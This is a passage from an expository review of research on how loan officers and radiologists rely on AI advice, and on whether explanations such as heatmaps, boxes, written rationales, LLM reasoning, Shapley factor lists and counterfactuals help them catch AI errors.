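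A lender could not simply copy this pay scheme. Jung could reward an officer for a correct rejection because all the applicants had received a loan, so their repayment was known. A real lender sees repayment only on the loans it approves (the selective labels problem), so it can penalise bad approvals but not bad refusals. Officers paid that way have a reason to avoid risky approvals, and if the model recommends denial, the safest choice is to agree with it.

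### Discriminatory recommendations

Human oversight did not prevent discrimination in a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, although its supporters often hope that a person will notice when a model treats some groups unfairly. In the study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some participants used an AI programmed to be fair, and others used a generic one that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that participants were equally likely to follow either.

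The Commission's accounts of the experiment differ in emphasis. The EU Policy Lab (2024) first reported that participants had largely ignored the AI's advice, while the EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both can be true. Participants agreed with the recommendation in about 55% of cases, and on a yes-or-no question someone who never looked at the advice could easily agree with it half the time. But participants can't have ignored the advice completely, because the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, though not nationality bias.

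The officers would have struggled to do much better. When a model unfairly marks down women, their rejections look like any others, each with some plausible weakness in the file. The unfairness shows up only when someone compares many similar men and women, which an officer handling one application at a time cannot do.

Jung studied the opposite case, in which the advice was the same for men and women and any bias had to come from the officer. In a second round, one group of officers could read recommendations they were told came from ChatGPT, another could also question the chatbot, and a third had no AI. Jung had fixed the recommendations in advance and used GPT-4o only to write two reasons for each and to answer questions. In each set of ten applications, eight recommendations were right and two advised approving loans that had later defaulted.

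Loan officers who received AI advice made better decisions than those who didn't, but officers who could question the AI did no better than those who could only read its advice. When the AI wrongly recommended approval, officers who could question it were more likely to follow the advice if the applicant had a man's name. They asked more questions about applications with women's names. The applicant's gender made no difference when the advice was right, or among officers who could only read the advice.

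In a sense, the women's applications received better oversight, because officers challenged the AI more often when it was wrong about them. If the officers had done the same for men, they would have approved fewer bad loans. Their decisions were not neutral even though the AI's advice was, because they chose when to be sceptical of it.

The AI in this experiment was much more accurate than GPT-4o was at the time. When Jung asked GPT-4o to judge the 50 loans, it got only 48% right, while officers without AI or extra pay got 56% right. The benefit of the advice therefore depends on the accuracy that Jung built into the experiment's AI.

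### How free officers are to disagree

A loan officer who notices a mistake may not be able to correct it. To find out what constrains people in German consumer lending, Züger and colleagues conducted 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten worked for lenders, and the others included staff of the financial regulator BaFin and of Schufa, the main German credit bureau.

In the process they describe, the bank's system combines its own data on the applicant with an outside credit score and shows a traffic light. The front-desk adviser should reject the loan on red and generally approve it on green. Yellow means the system can't decide, and the adviser passes the application to a risk analyst, who can consider other evidence and decide largely independently of the system. The analyst therefore has much more freedom than the adviser, though both count as human involvement. Managers set the rules behind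 the lights, so they have made much of the decision before the adviser or the analyst sees the application.

The application form can be as much of an obstacle as the rules. One banker complained that online applications have no free-text field, so customers whose situation doesn't fit the boxes cannot explain it. Advisers sometimes get round this by handling the case manually. One interviewee recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave, which the bank made only because an employee found their situation reasonable and suggested processing it by hand.

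Staff also need to know how the system they are overriding works. The systems in this study follow fixed rules and do not use machine learning, but some of the people who used them daily called them AI and overestimated what they could do. Someone who believes the computer has learned from millions of cases will probably hesitate longer before overriding it than someone who knows it applies rules written by head office.

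Züger and colleagues conclude that staff who fear serious consequences for a single bad decision may be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation. Bonuses matter too, since an employee paid for the amount lent will take more risks than one paid for accurate forecasts. These are experts' impressions of how their industry works. The study did not measure how often anyone overrode the system or how the loans performed.

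The slider experiment hints that paperwork alone can keep employees from overriding a credit model. Many of the suppliers required an outside credit report with a recommended credit line before they would approve a sale. According to Costello and colleagues, employees at some suppliers had to follow the recommendation strictly, while others needed a senior manager's permission to depart from it. Moving the slider changed the credit line on the report itself, so the report matched what the employee wanted to do. Some of the extra departures from the model may therefore reflect judgements that employees already held but could now record.

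### Whether officers accept scores blindly

Loan officers often disagreed with a model's recommendations when researchers could see how they responded. The Zhejiang officers made most of their loans against the model's advice, and the suppliers in the slider experiment deviated widely from the recommended credit lines even before they had a slider. No study described here directly shows loan officers accepting credit scores blindly in their everyday work.

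Those figures cover only loans that lenders made, so they would not show it if officers often rejected applicants on the model's recommendation without checking it. The claims that tired officers accept recommendations without scrutiny, and that front-desk staff always follow the light, are inferences from profits, working conditions and interviews.

Jung's second round is the most direct test because it included deliberately wrong recommendations and some officers worked without AI. Even there, officers who followed a wrong approval were not necessarily careless, since some borrowers who later defaulted had applications that looked sound on paper, and the officers could not interview applicants. The European experiment shows that people fail to distinguish fair advice from unfair advice, but this would also be true of someone who ignored all advice.

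Radiology has much stronger evidence on this point. In several experiments, the same doctors read the same images with and without AI, and in two of these the researchers also tracked the doctors' eyes. None of these lending studies is comparable, and the one with planted errors included only wrong approvals. A lender could test wrong denials fairly easily by taking old loans that borrowers had repaid, attaching a recommendation to deny, and counting how many its officers turn down.

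## How explanations affect radiologists' reliance on AI

Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggested category and CheXpert's users saw a probability, both without an explanation. Many researchers expect radiologists to catch more errors if the AI explains its output. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, recommend explainable AI for breast imaging because it should let radiologists understand the algorithm's reasoning. An explanation can help radiologists catch errors if it gives them something to check. But it can also just make the AI look competent, which makes them more likely to accept its answer whether or not it is right.

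### When checking is worth the effort

In several early experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations did not reduce over-reliance. People followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, whether it was right or wrong. Some researchers took this as a sign that over-reliance is built into human thinking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that people weigh up, often unconsciously, whether checking the AI's answer is worth the effort. Bansal's participants answered reading-comprehension questions. Reading the AI's explanation took them about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question themselves, while accepting the AI's answer took no effort.

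As a simplified example, suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, a radiologist who checks its answer always ends up right, and a right answer is worth five minutes of her effort. Checking raises her chance of being right by 10 percentage points, so it is worth a tenth of five minutes, or 30 seconds. If checking takes 60 seconds without an explanation, an explanation will lead her to check only if it cuts that time to less than 30 seconds. An explanation has to make checking even faster when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right 98% of the time, checking is worth only 6 seconds.

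Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, which took much more work to solve alone, explanations reduced this over-reliance, and explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more money for right ones.

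Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations, because anyone can follow a suggested route and see whether it runs into a wall. A box around a shadow on an image saves a radiologist the search, but she still has to judge whether the shadow is a cancer. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, a box should help most with findings that are hard to spot but easy to recognise, such as a small fracture, and much less when the difficulty is telling a harmless lump from a dangerous one.

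### What each kind of explanation shows

A heatmap, also called a saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. A widely used method for producing one is Grad-CAM. An image-recognition network divides the image into a grid of cells and calculates how strongly each cell shows each of many visual patterns that it learned in training. Grad-CAM then works out how much the score for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, would rise if a pattern were slightly stronger. If *A*₁(*x*) is the strength of the first pattern in cell *x* and *w*₁ is the effect of that pattern on the score, then

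heat(*x*) = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*A*₂(*x*) + …).

Because the heat values can't fall below zero, the heatmap leaves out anything that counted against the diagnosis. It can also be very coarse. The network in *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) had a 7 by 7 grid, so on an X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell covers about 5 centimetres. The smooth colours on the screen come from stretching 49 values over the whole image. A heatmap also shows only where the evidence was, so it may show that the lower left lung mattered, but not whether the network responded to the density of a shadow, its edge or a wire lying across it.

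A box is simpler to read than a heatmap. Detection software learns from images on which radiologists have outlined abnormalities, and it predicts a box's position and a score. It usually displays only boxes that score above a cut-off, so the radiologist doesn't see spots that scored just below it. She also can't tell from a box what makes the spot suspicious. Heatmaps and boxes, like the list of factors behind a credit score, are local explanations because each concerns a single output.

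Example-based explanations show similar past cases. Some models use these comparisons to reach their answer. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* describes a breast-ultrasound model that shows radiologists the stored examples it matched to the new image, with scores for how much each match contributed to its result. Other systems choose a typical image of the diagnosis after the model has made it. In both cases, the radiologist has to work out how the images are alike. She usually doesn't see similar-looking images that turned out to have a different diagnosis, although these would be the most useful for spotting a mistake.

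Written rationales describe the evidence for a finding. Kayser and colleagues trained their model on sentences from routine radiology reports that link a finding to what is visible on the scan. The model first predicts a finding and then generates a sentence about the image to support it. If the prediction is wrong, the sentence resembles what a radiologist might say in support of the wrong finding. Such a rationale rarely includes evidence against its conclusion.

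Many systems also show a confidence figure, which is not really an explanation because it gives the radiologist nothing to check on the image. The software produces this figure by converting the network's score for each diagnosis into a percentage, and nothing in the network guarantees that the percentage is well calibrated. If it were, the radiologist could use it to identify which outputs most need checking.

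### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a model has learned that X-rays from portable machines usually come from very ill patients, and diagnoses pneumonia whenever an image contains the label these machines print. A written rationale about a hazy area in the right lung would be plausible but unfaithful, and would make the error harder to notice. A heatmap that highlighted the label would give the radiologist good reason to distrust the diagnosis, since it would be a faithful explanation but an implausible one.

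Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that explanations produced after the fact are either unfaithful to the model or not known to be faithful. If a simpler account reproduced everything a complex model does, people could understand the model directly and would not need a separate explanation. So such an explanation must leave something out, but it can still be accurate about what it covers. For example, a developer can test a heatmap by blanking out the highlighted region and seeing whether the model's score falls. A radiologist with a queue of patients can't run this test, so she mostly judges whether the explanation is plausible.

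An explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer can still help a radiologist with a single case if it includes a claim she can check. For example, if the AI writes that air has collected at the top of the left lung, she can look there. But she can't use the explanation to learn what kinds of mistakes the model tends to make.

Kayser and colleagues also distinguish both qualities from correctness, which is whether an explanation describes the image accurately. For example, an AI can correctly point out a cloudy area at the base of the lung and then wrongly call it pneumonia.

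### Heatmaps from biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice when a model relies on the wrong evidence. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, not radiologists. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice they received came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models could highlight areas with little bearing on the diagnosis.

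Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with heatmaps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore offset about a fifth of the loss in accuracy, and this difference could be due to chance. A heatmap that highlights an irrelevant area helps only if the clinician recognises that the area is irrelevant and then doubts the whole diagnosis. She might instead assume that the AI has detected something she can't see.

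### Boxes and similar cases

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment led by Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood, two computer scientists at Johns Hopkins University. They recruited 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, first alone and then with a diagnosis from a simulated AI, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw a box around the abnormality, which the researchers called a local explanation, and others saw a similar image from an earlier patient, which they called a global explanation.

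When the AI was right, physicians shown boxes gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown similar cases. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with similar cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation, so it can't show whether either explanation was better than none.

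One of the cases fits well with the argument about how much effort checking takes. When the AI correctly reported a broken rib, 64% of physicians shown a box on the image gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those shown a similar case from another patient. Only the box showed them exactly which rib to look at.

Physicians agreed with the AI more quickly when it drew a box, even if its diagnosis was wrong, and the researchers warn that this could lead to over-reliance. But a box takes less time to look at than a second X-ray, so the physicians who agreed quickly weren't necessarily careless. Each physician saw only two wrong AI diagnoses, so the experiment might have missed a modest increase in errors.

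The AI's reported confidence also affected the results. When the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists more than similar cases only if the AI reported low confidence, but they helped the other physicians more only if it reported high confidence. Perhaps radiologists doubted a vague comparison when the AI reported low confidence, and the other physicians were impressed when it reported high confidence. We can't separate the effect of the reported confidence from that of the explanation, because the researchers drew tighter boxes and chose more typical examples when confidence was high. Although the physicians did better with boxes, they did not rate them as detectably more useful than similar cases.

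### Written rationales against heatmaps

Kayser and colleagues compared written rationales with heatmaps and varied whether the advice and the explanation were right. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, but most were not radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays. For 20, the AI gave only a suggested finding, and for the others it added a heatmap, a rationale or both. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated beforehand how accurate each explanation was.

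Across all cases, no type of explanation made a significant difference. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants who saw only a rationale were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. A wrong finding was most dangerous when it came with a fairly accurate description of the image, which made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and participants were misled by explanations that the radiologists had rated highly.

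Inaccurate explanations of wrong findings helped participants notice the errors. Participants did best when they saw a heatmap and a rationale together, and right findings came with accurate explanations and wrong findings with inaccurate ones. They were then 6.3 points more accurate than without any explanation. This may be because people can check the rationale against the heatmap and suspect an error if, for example, the text describes the left lung but the heatmap highlights the right shoulder. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice, heatmaps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

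Participants ranked the rationales highest, although these explanations misled them most. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with rationales, even though the same model had produced all the findings. None of the explanations saved time. Participants took 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with only a heatmap, and about 43 with a rationale, whether or not it came with a heatmap.

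Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested heatmaps and confidence figures with a much less accurate AI. Forty radiographers, who take X-rays, and 54 radiography students looked for abnormalities in arms and hands. They saw a heatmap first, and later the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in this study. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. It also didn't improve the students' accuracy on examinations that showed an abnormality.

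The participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, which was reasonable given how often it was wrong. Each saw only three examinations, so they had little chance to learn when its heatmaps or percentages were misleading.

### Heatmaps on mammograms

The best result for heatmaps comes from Pesapane's experiment with secretly altered AI categories. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the radiologists read everything a third time with Grad-CAM heatmaps added. When they saw an altered category before making their own judgement, they followed it in 17.8% of readings with heatmaps, down from 36.1% without them. When they judged first, they abandoned a correct judgement for an altered category in 17.2% of readings, down from 33.9%. The least experienced radiologists improved most, and their rate of following an altered category they saw first fell from 41.7% to 20.0%.

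The researchers' adjusted estimate is smaller. In their model, heatmaps reduced the odds of following an altered category by 44%, which would lower a rate of 36.1% to about 24%. This would still be a large improvement, but the study's design leaves some doubt about whether the heatmaps caused it. All six radiologists read first alone, then with the AI, and finally with both the AI and the heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. By the third session they had already used this AI once, and may have learned that its categories were sometimes slightly off.

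The heatmaps may also have helped radiologists spot the altered categories in a way that would not work for real errors. If the researchers changed only the category, a mammogram that the AI had placed in category 2 could be labeled 3 but still have the heatmap of a 2. When a model makes a real mistake, the same computation produces both the category and the heatmap, so they are more likely to agree. Such a mismatch might explain why heatmaps, which show where the AI looked, helped radiologists so much with a task that depended on how suspicious the spot was.

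Another experiment found no clear gain from adding heatmaps to an AI's predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the last increase could be due to chance. The neurosurgeons went through the conditions in a fixed order, which should if anything have favoured the heatmaps. These accuracies are averages over all the scans, so the heatmaps could still have helped on the few where the AI was wrong.

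The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of these was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for understandability and trust. But people can like an explanation that makes their decisions worse, as Kayser's participants did.

### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases each. Every case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw advice from the language model GPT-4. Of these three, one group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short comments, and one saw a single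 diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The list of five raised accuracy by only 2.5 points over no AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues left in whatever errors GPT-4 made, rather than setting up a separate test of wrong advice, and afterwards counted how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. The ranges in the table are for cases in which GPT-4's explanation was accurate and cases in which it was not.

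| Form of advice | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five (first entry) | 65% | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists repeated GPT-4's errors about as often whether they were shown its reasoning or the plain diagnosis. Those shown the reasoning did better mainly because they accepted more of its correct diagnoses and because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, solving 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. That one extra correct diagnosis could add up to 5 points to a radiologist's score, so it could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage.

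Spitzer and colleagues found that the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. In a stricter check, they used only cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three versions. The reasoning then made no significant difference, and radiologists with the list of five did slightly better than those with step-by-step reasoning (95.8% against 94.0%). The researchers note that this check removes the cases where the form of advice mattered most. Their results support the conclusion that reasoning helps radiologists detect errors more than the list does, but not that it helps more than the plain diagnosis.

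The list did badly even though it often contained the answer. In three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong, the second was right, but radiologists mostly stuck with the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options feels complete, so people think less about other possibilities.

In one case from the experiment, a 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had spread. Almost every step in its step-by-step reasoning repeated a fact from the written description. One step was headed "Pathological Confirmation" but cited only the removal of the eye, which surgeons had done partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis. A radiologist can quickly check such reasoning without opening the scan, but this shows only whether the diagnosis fits the description, not whether GPT-4 read the image correctly.

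### A comparison with skin lesions

Research on other doctors and lay people shows more clearly how much expertise matters. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which primary care physicians and members of the public diagnosed skin lesions from images. They saw an AI diagnosis alone, with a written explanation from a language model, or with images of similar conditions.

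When the AI was right, written explanations raised the lay participants' accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other two forms of help. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. The written explanations also often made them more confident in wrong answers. Many of these explanations described vague features of the lesion that someone without medical training would struggle to confirm or rule out.

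The physicians were much harder to mislead, but the explanations didn't make them more accurate either. Their accuracy rose by 17.7% with written explanations and by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone, and the difference could be due to chance. The explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. This could matter in practice, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague or arrange a biopsy.

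### Why the results differ

An explanation can appear to help or harm depending on how often the AI is right. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 5 percentage points more of the right advice and 10 points more of the wrong advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises by 3.5 points. If it is right 60% of the time, their accuracy falls by 1 point. Rainey's AI was right in 57% of examinations and GPT-4 in up to 80% of Spitzer's cases, so the same explanation could look harmful in Rainey's experiment and helpful in Spitzer's. It would not have helped anyone catch an error in either experiment. A hospital could get a similar effect by telling its radiologists to accept the AI's advice more often.

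Expertise affects whether people can check an explanation. Written explanations misled lay people, as well as the students and non-specialist doctors in Kayser's study. The radiologists in Spitzer's study accepted about as many wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning as without it. But expertise doesn't make every explanation safe. Similar radiologists followed the first entry of a wrong list most of the time, and the physicians in Prinster's study, most of them radiologists, rejected few wrong diagnoses with either kind of explanation.

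Whether radiologists can check an explanation against the image also matters. A box around a rib lets them confirm a fracture in seconds, while a fluent sentence about a "subtle opacity" may be almost as hard to verify as the diagnosis itself. An explanation is most useful for catching errors if it looks different when the AI is wrong. Heatmaps sometimes do, and pairing one with a written rationale can also expose errors when the two contradict each other. The evidence that this works is promising but limited, since it comes from six radiologists tested with artificially altered categories and from Kayser's participants, few of whom were radiologists. Jabbour and colleagues also found, using biased models, that clinicians can easily overlook a suspicious heatmap.

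The experiments give little reason to expect that the other kinds of explanation help physicians catch more AI errors. Boxes and step-by-step reasoning helped physicians accept correct advice, while written rationales alone and lists of diagnoses tended to raise agreement with wrong advice. Similar past cases slowed physicians down without making them detectably better at rejecting errors. None of these experiments tested confidence figures separately enough to show what they add.

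Explanations help least when the AI misses an abnormality, because software can't draw a box around something it hasn't detected. In one of Prinster's cases, the patient had a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. When the AI wrongly called this X-ray normal, only 10 of 48 physicians gave the right diagnosis, and accuracy was about equally low with both kinds of explanation.

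## How explanations affect loan decisions

An explanation of a credit score refers to entries in the applicant's file rather than to an image. A loan officer typically sees the score or recommendation, the main factors for and against the applicant, and sometimes the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome. Whether the explanation helps the officer catch the model's mistakes depends largely on what else the officer knows.

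### What the officer sees

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) built a dashboard with most of the common types of explanation used in explainable AI (XAI). Users judged whether an applicant was creditworthy based on 11 facts, including income, loan size and whether the applicant had a credit history.

One chart showed how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant. A counterfactual explanation gave, in one sentence, the smallest change to the profile that would reverse the prediction. Users could also change the profile to see what the model would predict, or follow the steps of a decision tree that led to the result. These are all local explanations, meaning they explain a single prediction. Another graph showed how one fact, such as income, affects the model's predictions in general.

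The chart of factors used Shapley values, which come from a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members.

### A Shapley value with two factors

Suppose a model estimates that the average applicant has a 10% risk of default. It estimates a 30% risk for an applicant who paid a bill late last year and recently moved house. The factor list has to divide the extra 20 percentage points between these two facts.

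The software first calculates the model's average prediction given only one of the two facts. This might be 20% for the late payment alone and 14% for the move alone. The software then adds the facts one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages each fact's effect on the prediction.

| Order | Late payment adds | Move adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment first (10% → 20% → 30%) | 10 points | 10 points |
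| Move first (10% → 14% → 30%) | 16 points | 4 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 13 points | 7 points |

If *v*(L) is the prediction from the late payment alone, *v*(M) the prediction from the move alone, *v*(L, M) the prediction from both and *v*(0) the prediction from neither, then

contribution of the late payment = ½[*v*(L) − *v*(0)] + ½[*v*(L, M) − *v*(M)].

Three factors can be arranged in six orders, and ten can be arranged in more than 3.6 million, so software for larger models uses a faster calculation or estimates the average.

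Now suppose the lender rejects anyone above 15%, and the model would have given this applicant 10% without the late payment but 17.5% without the move. The smallest change that would get her the loan is removing the late payment. She can't undo a late payment, but the officer can check whether the record is correct.

### Why a contribution is not a cause of default

The 7 points deducted for moving house show how the model calculated the score, not how moving affects anyone's ability to repay. In the lender's past data, many people who moved may have done so because they lost a job and needed cheaper rent. If so, the job loss caused the defaults, and the model used moving as a predictor of them. An applicant who moved because she was promoted loses the same 7 points. Staying where she was would have protected her score without making her more likely to repay.

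A factor's contribution also depends on what else is in the data. Suppose the late payment appears twice, once in the lender's own records and once in the credit bureau's. The second entry adds no information, so the model still predicts 30%, but three factors now share the 20 points. Averaging over the six orders gives 6 points to each record of the late payment and 8 to the move. The move now ranks first, although nothing about the applicant has changed, and an officer who follows up only the top factor will wrongly ask about the move instead of the late payment.

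Officers may also draw general lessons from these lists. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) point out that showing people each factor's contribution lets them recognise relationships the AI found in its data that were new to them. This is useful when the relationship is real. But an officer who keeps seeing house moves on the list may start holding them against applicants who moved for good reasons.

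### Spotting a model that contradicts itself

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested whether people are better at correcting an algorithm when they see its rationale. They ran a field experiment at an Asian microlender, a company that makes small loans. Human evaluators and the algorithm assessed loan applications together under four conditions, which varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale.

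The joint decisions were better than those that people or the algorithm made alone, a result called complementarity, though the size of the gain varied across the four conditions. The algorithm was already very accurate, and evaluators usually did best to follow it. Lu told ASU News that the gains came from a relatively small set of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes.

Seeing the rationale helped evaluators choose better when to override the algorithm, though they did not override it much more often. They were more likely to disagree when the algorithm's output seemed self-contradictory, and these disagreements were more likely to improve the decision.

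Suppose a model recommends rejecting a market trader's loan application. Its explanation lists a low income as the main factor against her and large, regular bank deposits as a factor in her favour. Someone who deposits that much probably doesn't have a low income, so the evaluator has a reason to look further. He may find that the income figure dates from before she opened a second stall. Without the explanation, he would have seen only the recommendation to reject.

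A seeming contradiction can arise even when the model is working properly. In the Shapley example, the move added either 4 or 10 points depending on whether the model already had the late payment as an input, so the same fact can count differently for two applicants. Still, Wang and colleagues found that these contradictions indicated real errors often enough to be useful.

Better-chosen overrides can improve accuracy a lot even if their number hardly changes. In the earlier 1,000-case example, two people each overrode the AI 70 times, but one got 890 decisions right and the other got 950.

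Wang and colleagues also found that the effect of disagreement was not linear, and Lu says that too much disagreement made decisions worse. One would expect this if evaluators started with the most suspicious recommendations. Their first overrides would mostly correct errors, but as they moved to less suspicious cases, they would increasingly overturn correct recommendations.

Evaluators who decided less like the algorithm disagreed with it more, but this did not improve the joint decisions. For example, an evaluator who always gives more weight to savings than the model does will often override it, but that preference is not evidence that the model has misjudged a particular applicant.

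Lu told ASU News that when people and AI worked together, they wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted. He calls this a gain in fairness because wrongful rejections harm qualified applicants, but it doesn't show whether men and women are treated equally. Wrongful rejections are difficult to count because lenders usually can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels.

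### Explanations combined with more information

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, studied how explanations interact with other information in a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information the evaluators had, whether the evaluators worked with the machine, and whether the machine explained its predictions.

Evaluators could not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only a large amount of information or only the explanations. When they had both, their involvement significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone.

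Lu and Zhang conclude that the combination of a factor list and a long file prompted evaluators to rethink cases actively. Evaluators connected newly noticed facts with others that had been easy to overlook, and some of these connections could correct the machine's mistakes. Suppose a factor list shows that the machine counted a sudden fall in a shopkeeper's bank balance against him. An evaluator who sees only the list can do little but agree or guess, while one who sees only the long file may never notice that the shopkeeper bought a large amount of stock three weeks earlier. An evaluator who has both knows that the fall needs explaining and can find the purchase that explains it.

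Striking figures in the accounts served as red flags in much the same way for Liu's loan officers, who had no algorithm.

A lender can usually reduce its default rate by approving fewer people, so a lower default rate alone doesn't show that decisions improved. But Lu and Zhang also found more accurate predictions, which suggests that evaluators didn't just become stricter.

Combining explanations with information also narrowed gender gaps. This could have benefited either sex, because lending staff don't always favour men. *Human-Algorithmic Bias* found that microloan evaluators' biases favoured women. Its simulations suggested that removing either of the two biases it identified would increase the platform's profits, mainly by raising approvals for men, especially those who would repay. Jung's Egyptian officers, however, were too generous to men. An explanation that led both groups to look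 again at doubtful cases might narrow the gap in men's favour in the microloan study and in women's favour in Egypt.

Zhang and Lu worked on both field experiments, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. In both experiments, explanations helped people who could use them to find particular errors.

### Laboratory studies with less to check

The laboratory results are less encouraging. In a study by He and colleagues, 306 people judged loan applicants, first alone and then with AI advice. Some explored the AI's explanations on a dashboard, others by chatting with an assistant. The chat gave people a somewhat better understanding of the system and more trust in it, but both groups clearly over-relied on the AI. Over-reliance was even greater when a large language model powered the chat. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which exploring an explanation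 leads people to overestimate how well they understand the system.

The task itself may have contributed to this result. Participants had only the 11 facts in the profile, and the explanations were about those same facts. If the chart showed that a low income had counted against an applicant, the participant had already seen the income and couldn't ask about it. In a similar condition of Lu and Zhang's experiment, evaluators had explanations but little information, and the explanations also added nothing. He and colleagues chose loan approval partly because lay people are familiar with it, so professionals might respond differently.

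Being able to question the AI in a chat did not help the loan officers in Jung's study either. Every officer with AI advice saw two written reasons for each recommendation, so the comparison shows the effect of adding the chat, not whether explanations help. Jung suggests that people tend to follow advice mechanically when they can't question it, and that a conversation gives them more room for their own judgement, including their biases.

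In a study of loan approval by Cau (2025), smallest-change explanations improved participants' overall accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. Factor lists did not improve accuracy relative to the other conditions. Smallest-change explanations also increased reliance on the AI and reduced mental effort when its predictions were correct, so at least part of the accuracy gain probably came from accepting more good advice rather than from catching errors.

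One possible reason is that the smallest change that would reverse a decision shows how close the case is to the cut-off. An approval looks fairly safe if the applicant would still get the loan with half her income, but if slightly less income would change the outcome, the officer knows that a small error in the income figure could affect the decision. A list of factors doesn't show this unless it also gives the score and the cut-off.

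Participants in Cau's study said they prioritized the facts of the loan, then the explanation, and last the AI's output. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were no more accurate than others, so a lender would gain little by choosing loan officers for this trait.

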